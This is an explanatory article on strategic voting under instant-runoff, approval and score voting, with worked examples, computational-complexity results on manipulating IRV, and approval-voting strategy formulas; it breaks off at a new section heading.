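# Strategic voting under instant-runoff, approval and score voting: does a system that is hard to game perform better than one that is easy to game?

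## The three voting rules and the dispute about strategy

Instant-runoff, approval and score voting are methods of filling a single office when more than two candidates stand. Reformers propose each of them as a replacement for plurality voting, in which every voter marks one name and the candidate with the most marks wins. Under plurality, supporters of a minor candidate have a reason to vote for someone else, because a vote for a candidate with no chance does not help decide between the two who have one. The alternative rules reduce this incentive but do not remove it. Each sometimes rewards voters for casting a ballot that differs from their honest one. Specialists in social choice theory (the mathematical study of collective decisions) call this strategic voting or "manipulation", a technical term that does not imply fraud.

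Under instant-runoff voting (IRV), it is hard to work out which strategic vote would help, while the useful strategies under approval and score voting are simple. Reformers disagree about whether this makes IRV better or worse.

### Ballots and counts

Under IRV, voters rank the candidates and officials count the ballots in rounds (McCune and Wilson, 2026, *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*). A candidate with a majority of the first places on the ballots still in play wins. If nobody has one, the candidate with the fewest first places is eliminated, and each of that candidate's ballots goes to the next remaining candidate ranked on it. A ballot whose ranked candidates have all been eliminated is "exhausted" and no longer counts, so the winner may finish with less than half of the ballots cast. Theorists call IRV the Hare method, and it is known as preferential voting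 in Australia, the alternative vote in the United Kingdom and ranked-choice voting in the United States. An MIT Election Lab explainer updated in June 2026 lists India's presidential elections and elections to the Australian House of Representatives among the national uses. In the United States, Alaska and Maine hold statewide IRV contests and 36 cities use the rule.

Under approval voting, voters approve as many candidates as they like, without ranking them, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Brams and Fishburn gave the method its first full analysis in *Approval Voting* (*American Political Science Review*, 1978). They observed that with m candidates a voter has 2<sup>m</sup> − 1 effectively different ballots, or seven for three candidates, because approving everybody has the same effect as approving nobody.

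Under score voting, also called range voting, each voter grades every candidate on a fixed scale, say 0 to 10, and the candidate with the highest total wins. *Electoral Systems Simulator* (2026) defines the winner by the highest mean score, which gives the same result when every voter grades every candidate. Approval voting is score voting with only two grades.

A voter who is not indifferent between any two candidates can rank them honestly in only one way, but can approve or score them honestly in more than one. Much of the argument about strategy under approval and score voting depends on this difference. For example, two voters may both like the left-wing candidate best, the centrist next and the right-wing candidate least, yet one approves only the left-wing candidate while the other also approves the centrist. Both ballots are sincere, because neither voter has approved a candidate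 while withholding approval from one they like better.

### Kinds of strategic vote

*The Limits of Vulnerability to Manipulation as an Argument for Electoral Reform* (Laiho, 2026) sorts strategic votes into two broad families. Compromising means raising a less-liked candidate on the ballot to stop a worse one from winning, as when a minor party's supporter votes for the more tolerable of two front-runners. Burying means placing a rival lower on the ballot than the voter sincerely would, to help a preferred candidate.

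*Comparing single-winner voting methods*, a guide from FairVote, an American organisation that campaigns for IRV, adds two types to these. A pushover voter supports a weak opponent so that it reaches the final count instead of a stronger one. This tactic exploits non-monotonicity, a property of IRV and some other multi-round rules that means a candidate can lose by gaining first-place rankings or win by having fewer. A bullet voter supports only one candidate where the ballot allows more. This is strategic if the voter likes a second candidate enough to support them but holds back, and sincere if the voter likes nobody else. Score voting also allows exaggeration, which means giving a candidate the top or bottom score when one's real opinion lies in between.

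### Why every rule is open to strategy

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, applies to any rule that picks a single winner from voters' rankings of three or more candidates, without using chance or restricting how voters may rank them. Under any such rule, as Conitzer and Walsh explain in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, either one particular voter's favourite always wins, some candidate can never win, or a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking. Hardly anyone would accept either of the first two, so better design cannot remove every opportunity for strategic voting under these rules.

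The theorem proves that such situations exist, but not how many there are. As Laiho points out, when all voters agree on a favourite, none of them has a reason to misreport their preferences under any sensible rule.

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the result on rankings from a more general theorem that also covers approval and score voting, whose ballots are not rankings. The theorem applies to what he called game forms, meaning any procedure in which people choose among actions and their choices together determine an outcome. Marking approvals and giving scores are both such actions. A strategy is dominant for a person if it serves that person's goals at least as well as any alternative, whatever everybody else does. Gibbard proved that a game form can guarantee everyone a dominant strategy, whatever their preferences, only if it is trivial, which in essence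 means that it has a dictator or no more than two possible outcomes.

Under approval voting, a voter who prefers L to C and C to R must decide whether to approve C as well as L. If L and C are the two frontrunners, approving C may make L lose. If C and R are the frontrunners, not approving C may let R win. The best ballot therefore depends on how other people vote, which the voter has to guess however well the system is designed.

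However, having to guess is a milder burden than having to lie. Vlek points out in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of lecture slides on the 1973 paper, that one can speak of manipulating a game form only after settling which action honestly represents each set of preferences. That action is obvious for a ranked ballot, but an approval ballot may allow several. Brams and Fishburn showed that, with three candidates, the voter just described always does at least as well by approving L alone or L and C together as by casting any other ballot. Approving C without L never beats approving both. A self-interested voter therefore chooses between two ballots, both of which are sincere.

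Brams and Fishburn concluded that approval voting is the "most sincere and most strategyproof" of the single-ballot systems in which voters give each candidate either one vote or none. IRV and score voting are not among these systems, so the result does not establish how approval voting compares with either.

### One election under three rules

In an invented election that illustrates the differences, 100 voters choose among a left-wing candidate L, a centrist C and a right-wing candidate R.

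| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | L | C | R |
| 35 | R | C | L |
| 13 | C | L | R |
| 12 | C | R | L |

In two-candidate contests, C would beat L 60–40, because every R voter prefers C to L, and would beat R 65–35. A candidate who beats every rival one-on-one is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who argued that such a candidate should be elected.

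On sincere ballots, IRV elects L instead. The first count gives L 40, R 35 and C 25. C is eliminated, 13 of C's ballots pass to L and 12 to R, and L wins 53–47. Reformers call this a centre squeeze. Rivals on both sides of a broadly liked centrist take so many first choices that the centrist is eliminated before anyone's second choices can help. *The Center Squeeze Effect*, published by the Center for Election Science, the American organisation that promotes approval voting, gives a similar example, in which a centrist whom about two thirds of voters prefer to either rival is eliminated first. The real elections usually cited are Burlington, Vermont, in 2009 and Alaska in 2022. Many social choice theorists regard such a result as sub-optimal, according to *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026).

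*The Australian Vote* (2025) proves a limit to the squeeze by showing that IRV always elects a Condorcet winner who, at any point in the count, holds more than a third of the ballots. While three or more candidates remain, a candidate with more than a third of the vote cannot be last, so the Condorcet winner reaches the final pair and wins. C would need 34 first-place votes to be sure of winning and has 25.

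Now suppose that six of the R voters foresee this result and compromise by ranking C first and R second. The first count becomes L 40, C 31, R 29. R drops out, the remaining 29 R ballots pass to C, and C wins 60–40. All 35 R voters prefer this to a victory for L. The six also run no risk, as long as the other camps vote sincerely. If too few of them had switched, L would have won as before, and if all 35 R voters had switched, C would still have won 60–40. Slinko and White (2008), in *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?*, call a strategic vote "safe" when the voter cannot end up worse off however many like-minded voters join in. They proved that a safe strategic vote is sometimes possible under every non-dictatorial rule in which each of three or more candidates can win.

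L's supporters can respond with a pushover strategy, in which some of them rank R first and L second so that R overtakes C in the first round and L meets the weaker opponent. No number of pushover voters makes L's victory certain, however. If two L voters do this, R and C tie for last place and the election depends on how officials break the tie. If three do, the first count is L 37, R 32, C 31, and C drops out. L then gains 13 ballots and R gains 18 (12 from C's own supporters and six from the compromisers), for a 50–50 tie. If four do, R, the candidate all 40 L voters like least, wins 51 to 49. Burying C would achieve nothing, since L stays in the count to the end and officials never consult the lower rankings on an L ballot.

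R loses to both rivals head-to-head, which makes R the Condorcet loser. McCune and Wilson note that IRV, ties aside, can never elect such a candidate, but this guarantee covers only the preferences on the ballots as cast. R can still win if even one L voter too many votes strategically.

Under approval voting, suppose that 20 of the 40 L voters and 10 of the 35 R voters approve C as well as their favourite, and that C's own supporters approve only C. C wins with 55 approvals to L's 40 and R's 35. If the 20 L voters switch to bullet voting, approving only L, the totals become L 40, C 35, R 35, and L wins. To find this move, they need only notice that C is the candidate L has to beat, which takes no knowledge of elimination orders. The R voters can find their response just as easily. If all 35 approve C, C wins with 60, and the L voters can do nothing more because they have already withdrawn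 all their approvals of C.

The same thing happens under score voting, with larger numbers. On a scale of 0 to 10, suppose L and R voters give their favourite 10, C 5 and the remaining candidate 0, while C voters give C 10, their second choice 4 and their last choice 0. C wins with 625 points, to 452 for L and 398 for R. If the L voters exaggerate and cut C to 0, C falls to 425 and L wins by 27 points. If the R voters then raise C to 10, C rises to 600 and wins.

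Under approval and score voting, as under IRV, it takes only six R voters to elect C, the compromise candidate. Under approval voting, six more approvals take C from 35 to 41, past L's 40. Under score voting, six R voters who raise C from 5 to 10 add 30 points, and C wins 455–452. Under IRV the six must rank C above R, the candidate they really want, whereas under approval and score voting they can keep giving R full support.

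The rescue depends on R voters being willing to change their ballots. If they don't, L wins under approval and score voting, as under sincere IRV. If both large camps approve only their favourites, the approval totals are 40, 35 and 25, the same result as under plurality voting.

### The two positions

FairVote's case for IRV rests on a property called later-no-harm, which means that ranking a further candidate can never hurt a candidate the voter has ranked higher. In the example, the L voters who ranked C second did not hurt L by doing so. FairVote infers that IRV is immune to burying and bullet voting, which it considers the most common strategies, and vulnerable to compromising only in rare circumstances. Pushover voting remains possible in principle, but a campaign would have to tell some of its own supporters to desert their candidate, and FairVote knows of no real election in which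 voters did so. Theorists have also proved that working out a successful strategic vote under IRV is computationally hard in the worst case. The argument is that if strategic opportunities are scarce and voters cannot find them, most people will rank the candidates in the order they like them.

Approval and score voting lack later-no-harm, and FairVote is severely critical of both. Its older statement *Why Approval Voting is Unworkable in Contested Elections* argues that voters who approve only their favourite will gain an advantage over those who support several candidates, as the ballot allows, and that campaigns will teach their supporters to approve only one. The 20 L voters who at first approved C illustrate the problem, because L would have won without those approvals. On this view, the strategy's simplicity makes the problem worse, since any competent campaign can explain it on a leaflet.

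Those on the opposing side first argue that openness to strategy doesn't measure anything voters should care about. The Center for Election Science's *Tactical Voting Basics* uses the example of a "random ballot" election, in which officials draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice. Nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under that rule, but nobody would want to be governed by it, since a candidate with very little support may win. A rule that performs slightly worse when voters are strategic may still do better with every voter strategic than random ballot does with every voter honest. The argument is sound, but it shows only that resistance to strategy is different from quality, and leaves open whether approval voting in particular performs well.

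Advocates of approval and score voting point out that voters can always safely give their favourite the maximum under these rules. Rules with this property satisfy what the Center for Election Science calls the favourite betrayal criterion. IRV fails it, which is why the six R voters had to put C ahead of R. The Center adds that voters can betray a favourite without calculating anything. It argues that many will promote the more acceptable front-runner out of habit or instinct, and that IRV will then work much like plurality voting. If so, the difficulty of finding the perfect strategy offers little protection, because voters will use a crude one. Under approval voting, by contrast, voters who fear the other side have a reason to support a compromise candidate, and the Center expects centrists to gain support from both sides.

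Each camp cites the criterion that its own rule passes and the rival rule fails. Later-no-harm means that adding a second choice cannot hurt a voter's first choice, while the favourite betrayal criterion means that voters never gain by placing another candidate above their favourite. Neither criterion measures how often voters would be tempted to withhold a second choice or abandon a first. MIT Election Lab says that advocates may overstate the narrower claim that IRV frees voters from having to think strategically.

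### Opportunity, difficulty and damage

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing questions that need separate evidence. One is about opportunity, the share of elections in which a strategic vote could produce a result that the voters casting it prefer. A single voter in a large electorate almost never changes the result, so researchers mostly study groups. They call it coalitional manipulation when a group of voters who prefer another candidate to the sincere winner could elect that candidate by changing their ballots together while everyone else votes sincerely. The six R voters under IRV are such a group, and so are the 20 L voters under approval voting.

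Difficulty is a separate matter, because a group that could change the result may never find out that it could. For their pushover reply, the L voters had to know the first-round totals to within a single vote and where C's transfers would go. For their compromise, the R voters had to know little more than that R would lose the final to L and that C would not. The same rule can therefore allow both hard and easy strategies, and a proof about the hardest cases does not necessarily apply to ordinary ones.

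The two camps also draw opposite conclusions from how hard a strategy is to use. Conitzer and Walsh list among the harms of strategic voting that well-informed voters cast more effective ballots than others, and that people waste effort working out how to vote. A strategy too hard for anyone to use avoids these harms, but one that is hard for most people and manageable for a campaign with good polling may do more harm than one that everybody knows. FairVote fears that approval voting will favour savvy voters over naive ones, while FairVote's opponents reply that such a simple strategy will soon become widely known. Only experiments and elections can establish how many voters adopt it.

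Damage, finally, is the effect on the outcome when voters do act strategically. Conitzer and Walsh describe how strategy can go wrong for everyone. Voters may abandon a widely liked candidate only because they expect others to, and the result then doesn't reflect how popular the candidate was. Strategy can also correct a fault in the rule. When six R voters compromised under IRV, C won instead of L, and 60 of the 100 voters prefer C to L. When the L voters stopped approving C under approval voting, L won instead of C, until the R voters responded. Laiho objects that the literature tends to treat manipulation as undesirable without explaining why, and he asks anyone who cites a measure of manipulability in a reform debate to name the harm and show that the measure tracks it. A simple count of manipulable elections fails that test because it would count the R voters' rescue of C and the L voters'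 removal of C as one case each.

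## How hard it is to work out a strategic vote under instant-runoff voting

The argument that IRV protects elections because voters cannot find useful strategic ballots goes back to *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (1989) by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick. They conceded that every reasonable rule is open to strategy in principle, but argued that a rule might still be safe in practice if officials can count the ballots quickly and a voter cannot quickly work out how to exploit the count.

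They asked whether a voter who knows how everybody else has voted can cast a ballot that makes a particular candidate win. Conitzer and Walsh point out that a voter who can answer this for one candidate can do the same for each of the others, and so find the best winner within reach. No real voter knows every other ballot, but the assumption strengthens a proof of difficulty, because a calculation that is hard with full information will not be easier with less. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2010), in *Using Complexity to Protect Elections*, reason in the same way about other attacks on elections, and describe computational complexity as a possible "shield".

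### NP-completeness

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. The class NP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer is quick to check given a solution. The voter's problem is in NP under any rule with a quick count, because anyone can check a proposed ballot by counting it with the others.

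NP-complete problems are the hardest problems in NP. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a list of 300 names is easy, but nobody knows a significantly faster way to find one than trying all the groups. A computer can quickly translate this problem into any of tens of thousands of other NP-complete problems, and back, so a fast method for one would solve them all quickly. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026. To prove that a new problem is NP-complete, theorists show that it is in NP and then translate a known NP-complete problem into it, which is called a reduction.

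Researchers often assumed the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that NP-complete problems such as 3-SAT (deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied) need exponential time. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so it can no longer justify assuming exponential running times. The refutation leaves NP-completeness intact, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that it does not extend to NP problems in general. It also gives strategists no practical tool, because Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) calculates that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

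A more serious limitation is that NP-completeness describes only the worst case. No known method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly, but most instances, including all those that come up in practice, may still be easy.

### A quick method for simpler rules

Under many rules the voter's problem is easy. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick solved it with a "greedy" procedure, which fills each place on the ballot in turn and never goes back. The voter puts the favoured candidate first, then gives second place to any other candidate who can take it without overtaking the favourite, and fills the remaining places the same way. If no remaining candidate fits the next place, no ballot can elect the favourite.

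The Borda count is a convenient example. With four candidates, it gives 3 points to the first choice on each ballot, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and 0 to the last. Suppose five people have voted and a sixth prefers W to X, X to Y, and Y to Z.

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the other five voters | 8 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Total if the sixth votes W, X, Y, Z (sincere) | 11 | 12 | 10 | 3 |
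| Total if the sixth votes W, Z, Y, X (greedy) | 11 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

On a sincere ballot X wins. Using the greedy method, the voter puts W first, which brings W to 11 points. The voter can't put X second, because two more points would take X to 12, but can safely put Z second. Y can safely go third, which leaves X last. W wins, and the voter has buried X without needing to understand that tactic.

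Bartholdi and colleagues proved that this works whenever a rule meets two conditions. The rule must elect the candidate with the highest score, and a candidate's score must never fall when a voter changes their ballot but keeps that candidate above everyone they were above before. To see why these conditions suffice, suppose the voter gets stuck although some winning ballot exists. The unplaced candidate ranked highest on that winning ballot, X, is above all the other unplaced candidates there and does not beat the favourite. If the voter put X in the next free place on their own ballot, X would be above only those other candidates. X would then score no higher than on the winning ballot, and the favourite, in first place, would score no lower. X would still not beat the favourite, so the voter could have placed X after all.

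With m candidates, the method takes at most about m² score calculations, or 100 for ten candidates. It works for plurality, Borda, Copeland's method (which counts wins and losses in one-on-one contests) and maximin (which judges candidates by their worst one-on-one result). Under approval and score voting, a voter who wants only to elect one particular candidate needs no such method, because no ballot works better than giving that candidate the maximum and everyone else nothing.

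### Why the method fails under IRV

Under IRV, ranking your favourite candidate first can make that candidate lose. The following three-candidate example is slightly adapted from *The Strategy of Single Transferable Vote* (Carrasco, McLennan and colleagues, 2025). Of 100 voters, 40 rank D first; 30 rank E, F, D; 15 rank F, E, D; and 15 rank F, D, E. One more voter wants D to win, and officials will break any tie between E and F by eliminating E. If this voter ranks D first, E is eliminated and F beats D by 60 votes to 41. If the voter ranks E first instead, F is eliminated and D beats E by 55 votes to 46.

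If the last voter ranks D first, E and F tie for last place with 30 votes each. E is eliminated, all 30 E ballots pass to F, and F beats D by 60 to 41. If the voter ranks E first instead, F is last and is eliminated. The F ballots split evenly, and D beats E by 55 to 46. Someone using the greedy method would rank D first, find that D loses, and wrongly conclude that D cannot win.

Such a reversal breaks the second condition, since ranking D lower on a ballot helps D. With more candidates, a single ballot can tip a close elimination in an early round and, because ballots transfer, another in a later round. The first elimination determines where transfers go, and therefore which later eliminations are close. A voter cannot choose a first preference before considering the rest of the ballot, because the right first choice may depend on what the second choice can achieve three rounds later.

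### Turning a puzzle into an election

If the greedy method fails for a voting rule, some other fast method might still find a strategic vote. Showing that no fast method exists, assuming P and NP differ, requires a reduction from a problem known to be NP-hard. Bartholdi and colleagues gave one for a variant of Copeland's method that chess federations use to break ties. It scores each tied player by adding up the scores of the opponents that player has beaten.

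The proof starts from a logic puzzle in which each statement contains three terms, and the solver must set every variable to true or false so that each statement has at least one true term. In the corresponding tournament, each statement becomes a player three points behind the favourite, and each variable becomes an unplayed game between two others. A statement's player catches up only if all three opponents corresponding to its terms win their games. Choosing results for the unplayed games that make the favourite win outright therefore solves the puzzle. The proof then turns the tournament into an election in which one voter's ranking decides the open contests.

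Defenders of IRV rely on a result that Bartholdi and Orlin proved in 1991. As Conitzer and Walsh report, they showed that the voter's problem is NP-complete under the single transferable vote (STV), the family of rules that includes IRV. This holds even when there is only one seat to fill, which makes STV identical to IRV. Few rules in common use are hard in this sense for one voter who knows every ballot and whose vote has the same weight as everyone else's.

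Their proof uses a covering puzzle, in which a solver is given a collection of items and a list of three-item sets and must determine whether a limited number of those sets can together contain every item. The matching election has a small group of weak candidates for each set, with votes so close that the strategist's ballot decides which of two candidates in the group is eliminated first. Eliminating one first represents picking the set, and sends votes to the candidates who stand for its items. Eliminating the other first sends votes to a candidate who stands for the limit on the number of sets. The strategist's favourite wins only if all the item candidates and the limit candidate receive enough transfers to outlast the favourite's main rival. A ballot that elects the favourite therefore identifies a choice of sets that solves the puzzle.

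This construction needs several candidates for every set and another for every item, so even a small puzzle produces an election with dozens of candidates. The theorem concerns what happens as the number of candidates grows without limit. According to Carrasco and colleagues, Bartholdi and Orlin also recognised that the rule's complexity could be a drawback, because it might confuse less sophisticated voters.

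### Elections with few candidates

With a fixed number of candidates, one voter's problem is no longer hard in the theoretical sense, because the voter can try every ranking. Three candidates allow 6 complete rankings, five allow 120 and ten allow 3,628,800. A person can test six by hand, and a computer can test millions, particularly since it can count identical ballots as a group.

Some methods are faster than trying every possible ranking. Walsh (2009), in *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote*, cites a procedure by Conitzer whose running time grows in proportion to the number of voters times 1.62<sup>m</sup>, where m is the number of candidates. For ten candidates, 1.62<sup>m</sup> is about 124, compared with 3.6 million possible rankings.

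The problem becomes hard in theory again under different assumptions. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang, in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, noted that earlier work had assumed unlimited numbers of candidates and voters, and set out to remove that assumption. Walsh reports that they found a coalition's problem under STV can be NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) with only three candidates if voters carry different weights, or if the coalition is uncertain about other people's votes. Weighted votes matter at shareholder meetings, but an ordinary public election gives everyone the same weight.

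Walsh cites a method by Coleman and Teague for working out a strategic vote by a coalition of k equally weighted voters with full information. It takes time proportional to m!(n + mk), where m is the number of candidates, n is the number of voters and m! is the number of possible rankings. With five candidates, 100,000 voters and a coalition of 5,000, the method takes about 15 million basic steps. With ten candidates, it takes roughly half a trillion, which an ordinary computer can still manage. If a campaign could see every ballot, it would therefore have little trouble with the calculation.

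### Are hard cases common?

Even with many candidates, difficult elections might be rare. Walsh tested this by generating millions of STV elections with up to 128 candidates and 128 voters. For each election, a computer either found a ballot with which one additional voter could elect a randomly chosen candidate or proved that none existed. Most cases took a few seconds, and none took more than a few minutes. The search grew by a factor of only about 1.008 with each extra candidate, whereas the theoretical bound of 1.62<sup>m</sup> grows by a factor of 1.62 and exceeds 10<sup>26</sup> for 128 candidates.

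Random rankings are a poor imitation of public opinion, so Walsh also used votes that resembled one another and votes sampled from two real decisions, in which ten teams of NASA scientists ranked 32 possible spacecraft trajectories and a university hiring committee ranked three candidates. Working out a strategic vote was still easy. The experiments are limited mainly by having a single strategist in small electorates, and Walsh left open whether coalitions face a harder task in practice. The search did become laborious when there were many voters and many candidates, but one voter had almost no chance of changing the result in those elections.

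Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, explain in general terms why it is hard to design a voting rule that usually resists manipulation. When a few voters can change the result, it is usually because two candidates are nearly level, since a three-way near-tie is much less likely. The strategists therefore usually have only two possible winners to find. They can find the first by counting the votes with any ballots of their own. They then try each other candidate in turn, with everyone in the group ranking that candidate first and the known winner last, and see whether the result changes. With ten candidates, this takes at most ten counts.

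The method always succeeds if exactly two candidates could win, depending on how the group votes, and the election is "weakly monotone". This roughly means that if the group can elect a candidate, ranking that candidate first and another last will at least stop the other from winning. Any rule that has a quick count and usually meets both conditions is therefore usually easy to exploit. Making the count slow would not help much, because officials need a program that works in practice, and strategists could use the same program.

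Conitzer and Sandholm checked how often the conditions hold by drawing 1,000 manipulable elections at a time. With three candidates and voters who leaned towards a common ranking, the share that met the conditions approached 100% for every rule they tested, including STV, as the electorate grew. It still exceeded 70% when votes were completely random. With five candidates, STV was the only rule whose share did not approach 100%. Conitzer and Sandholm attribute this at least partly to their conservative estimate, which counts any election in which two eliminations could be changed as failing the conditions.

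The result is therefore weaker for IRV than for most rules. It also doesn't guarantee that the method will find the strategy in the example with D, E and F, where ranking D first and F last leaves F the winner even though another ballot elects D. The method still finds it, because when the voter tries to elect E by ranking E first and F last, F drops out and D wins.

Carrasco and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument, calling the NP-completeness result "largely irrelevant in large elections". In a large electorate, one vote is very unlikely to decide any elimination, and the chance that it decides two is negligible. A voter can therefore ignore the long chains of close eliminations on which Bartholdi and Orlin's proof depends, which makes the problem much simpler. In four-candidate elections, they found that opportunities for one voter to gain by changing the first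 elimination were, in total, less than half as likely as opportunities at the stage with three candidates left. They advise voters to consider only that stage. This argument applies only to individuals, because a coalition of thousands may be able to change several eliminations.

### Voters with a capable adviser

Most people will not write a program to search for a strategic ballot, but they might ask a language model for one. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark to test how well that would work. The model receives a voter's true preferences, the other four ballots and an explanation of the rule, and must return a ballot. The benchmark covers plurality, Borda, approval, IRV and a Copeland rule, with three to five candidates. A strategic ballot would help in only half of its 600 elections, so the test also shows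 when models vote strategically without any benefit to the voter.

The paper describes the test but gives no accuracy figures for any language model, so it doesn't show whether IRV is harder for models than the other rules. It does report that, in elections where some strategic ballot helps, a ballot chosen at random improves the result 29.9% of the time under IRV, 26.9% under plurality, 21.7% under Copeland, 18.7% under approval and 12.8% under Borda.

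This order does not mean that IRV is the easiest rule to exploit, because the percentages leave out elections in which no strategic ballot would help and so don't show how common opportunities are. The plurality figure is close to the chance of putting the right candidate first by luck, which averages 26% over three, four and five candidates. The IRV figure is similar, which suggests that in small elections the first place on an IRV ballot also often determines whether a strategic ballot works. The approval figure depends on the benchmark's definition of a sincere ballot, which is approving exactly the top half of the candidates, rounded up. A voter who approves only a favourite therefore counts as strategic.

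The program that marks the answers is a better guide to what an adviser could do, because it tries every possible ballot, at most 120 rankings or 32 sets of approvals, and finds the best one every time. An assistant that can write and run a short program could do the same, even if it reasons poorly about eliminations unaided. For a voter with such help, the arithmetic does not prevent strategic voting in an election of this size, though missing information may. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues mention earlier work in which IRV was comparatively difficult for neural networks with limited information to exploit.

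### How much one insincere ballot can be worth

Voters will put more effort into a difficult calculation if the reward is large. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) measures the reward by comparing strategic voting with bringing like-minded people to the polls. A rule's "manipulation leverage" is the smallest number of extra copies of a voter's sincere ballot that guarantees, in every possible election, a result at least as good for that voter as the best strategic ballot. Any larger number of copies must also guarantee this.

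With n voters and m candidates, the leverage is n − 1 for IRV, about half of that for plurality, and m − 2 for Borda. One of the authors' examples shows where the difference comes from. With 41 voters, it looks like this:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 (the strategist) | c1, c2, c3, c4 |
| 1 | c4, c1, c2, c3 |
| 10 | c2, c3, c4, c1 |
| 10 | c3, c4, c1, c2 |
| 19 | c4, c3, c2, c1 |

Under IRV, c1 is eliminated first and the strategist's ballot passes to c2. This puts c2 one vote ahead of c3, so c3 is eliminated next and c4, the strategist's last choice, wins. If the strategist ranks c3 first instead, c2 is eliminated before c3, and c3 beats c4 by 21 to 20. The same lie also elects c3 under Borda, but there two more sincere voters with the strategist's preferences would achieve as much. Eight more would change nothing under IRV, because their ballots would also pass to c2 and help to eliminate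 c3. Only 40 extra voters, enough to give c1 an outright majority, would guarantee a result at least as good however officials break ties.

A rule that always elects a majority's first choice can have a leverage of at most n − 1, because that many copies turn the voter's own group into a majority. IRV is as bad as such a rule can be on this measure. A strategic vote under IRV can be worth more to a voter in the right position than any realistic effort to raise turnout, so there is less reason to hope that voters won't bother to look for one.

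But leverage describes only the most extreme election possible, not how often such elections occur or how hard they are to recognise. Berker and colleagues need just one example to establish that a rule's leverage is at least a given size, and theirs depends on a tie between c2 and c3 and on c3 beating c4 by one vote. Leverage can even rank rules in the opposite order from how often they can be manipulated. Borda has the lowest leverage of any rule that treats voters equally and lets every candidate win in some election, if the leverage must stay limited however many people vote. Yet Carrasco and colleagues cite simulations by Chamberlin in which, with three candidates, Borda was manipulable most often and STV least often. The analysis of leverage also deals with ranked ballots, so it gives no figure for approval or score voting to compare with IRV's.

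### Knowing the ballots and coordinating the voters

All the proofs and experiments above that treat the calculation as a problem for one voter assume that the voter knows the other ballots. In a real election, that information is hard to get, and a faster computer does not remove this difficulty. Berker and colleagues list some of the reasons: preferences shift during a campaign, nobody knows exactly who will turn out, and other people may be voting strategically or misleading anyone who asks how they intend to vote.

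Under IRV, a strategy that depends on an early elimination requires a lot of information. Carrasco and colleagues note that the strategist has to predict which candidates will remain if the plan works and which will remain if it fails. A poll of first choices is not enough, because the result also depends on the second and later choices of voters whose candidates are eliminated. A voter could average over many possible outcomes instead of predicting one, but Carrasco and colleagues consider the amount and accuracy of information this requires "still enormous".

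Compromising can be much easier to work out. In the earlier example with L, C and R, the six R voters might have needed only ordinary polls about one-on-one contests, not an exact forecast of the first count. Bartholdi and Orlin's theorem rules out a quick method that works in every election, however many candidates stand, but voters who only want to stop a disliked front-runner do not need such a method.

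Coordination is a further obstacle, even when everyone has the same information. A pushover strategy can backfire if too many supporters join in, as it did for the L voters in the same example. A campaign would therefore have to choose who switches, reach them and stop the rest from switching. It might also lose supporters by asking. Berker and colleagues cite research on Australian parties whose own voters punished them for issuing tactical how-to-vote cards in IRV elections. Compromisers do not need the same coordination, since the R camp could have sent all its members the same instruction.

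## The simple strategies of approval and score voting and where they lead

Under approval voting, each approval adds one vote to one candidate's total and leaves the other totals unchanged. A strategic voter can therefore decide separately for each candidate whether an extra vote would do more good than harm, without tracing eliminations as they would under instant-runoff.

### Whom to approve

An extra vote for a candidate changes the result only if that candidate is nearly tied with another for first place. Weber, in an article also called *Approval Voting*, turns this into a formula. Let u<sub>i</sub> be the value a voter places on a victory for candidate i, and let p<sub>ij</sub> be the chance that a near-tie for first place, if one occurs, is between i and j. The benefit of approving i is then proportional to the sum of p<sub>ij</sub>(u<sub>i</sub> − u<sub>j</sub>) over every other candidate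 j. The voter should approve i if this sum is positive and not approve i if it is negative.

In one of Weber's examples, a voter values A at 10, B at 5 and C at 0, and thinks a near-tie would be between A and B with probability 0.7, A and C with probability 0.2, and B and C with probability 0.1. For B, the sum is 0.7 × (5 − 10) + 0.1 × (5 − 0) = −3. The voter should approve only A, because a vote for B is much more likely to defeat A than to stop C. Swapping the A–B and B–C probabilities changes the sum for B to +3, and the voter should then approve both A and B.

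Few people could estimate the probability of a close race between every pair of candidates, but a plausible assumption makes this unnecessary. Weber supposes that if one candidate is twice as likely as another to be in a close race with a given opponent, the same is true for every other opponent. Each candidate i then has a single weight q<sub>i</sub>, and p<sub>ij</sub> is proportional to q<sub>i</sub> × q<sub>j</sub>. The sum is positive exactly when u<sub>i</sub> exceeds the average value of all the candidates, weighted by q. That average is the value the voter can expect from a close election, so the voter should approve every candidate who is better than that.

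| What the polls suggest | Weights of A, B, C | Expected value | Approve B (worth 5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | equal | 5 | makes no difference |
| A and B lead | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 6.75 | no |
| B and C lead | 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 | 3.25 | yes |

If one candidate is the clear leader and another the main challenger, the average lies close to the leader's value, slightly above it for voters who prefer the challenger and slightly below it for those who prefer the leader. A voter should then approve everyone they like better than the leader, and also approve the leader if they prefer the leader to the challenger.

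### Ballots that are never worth casting

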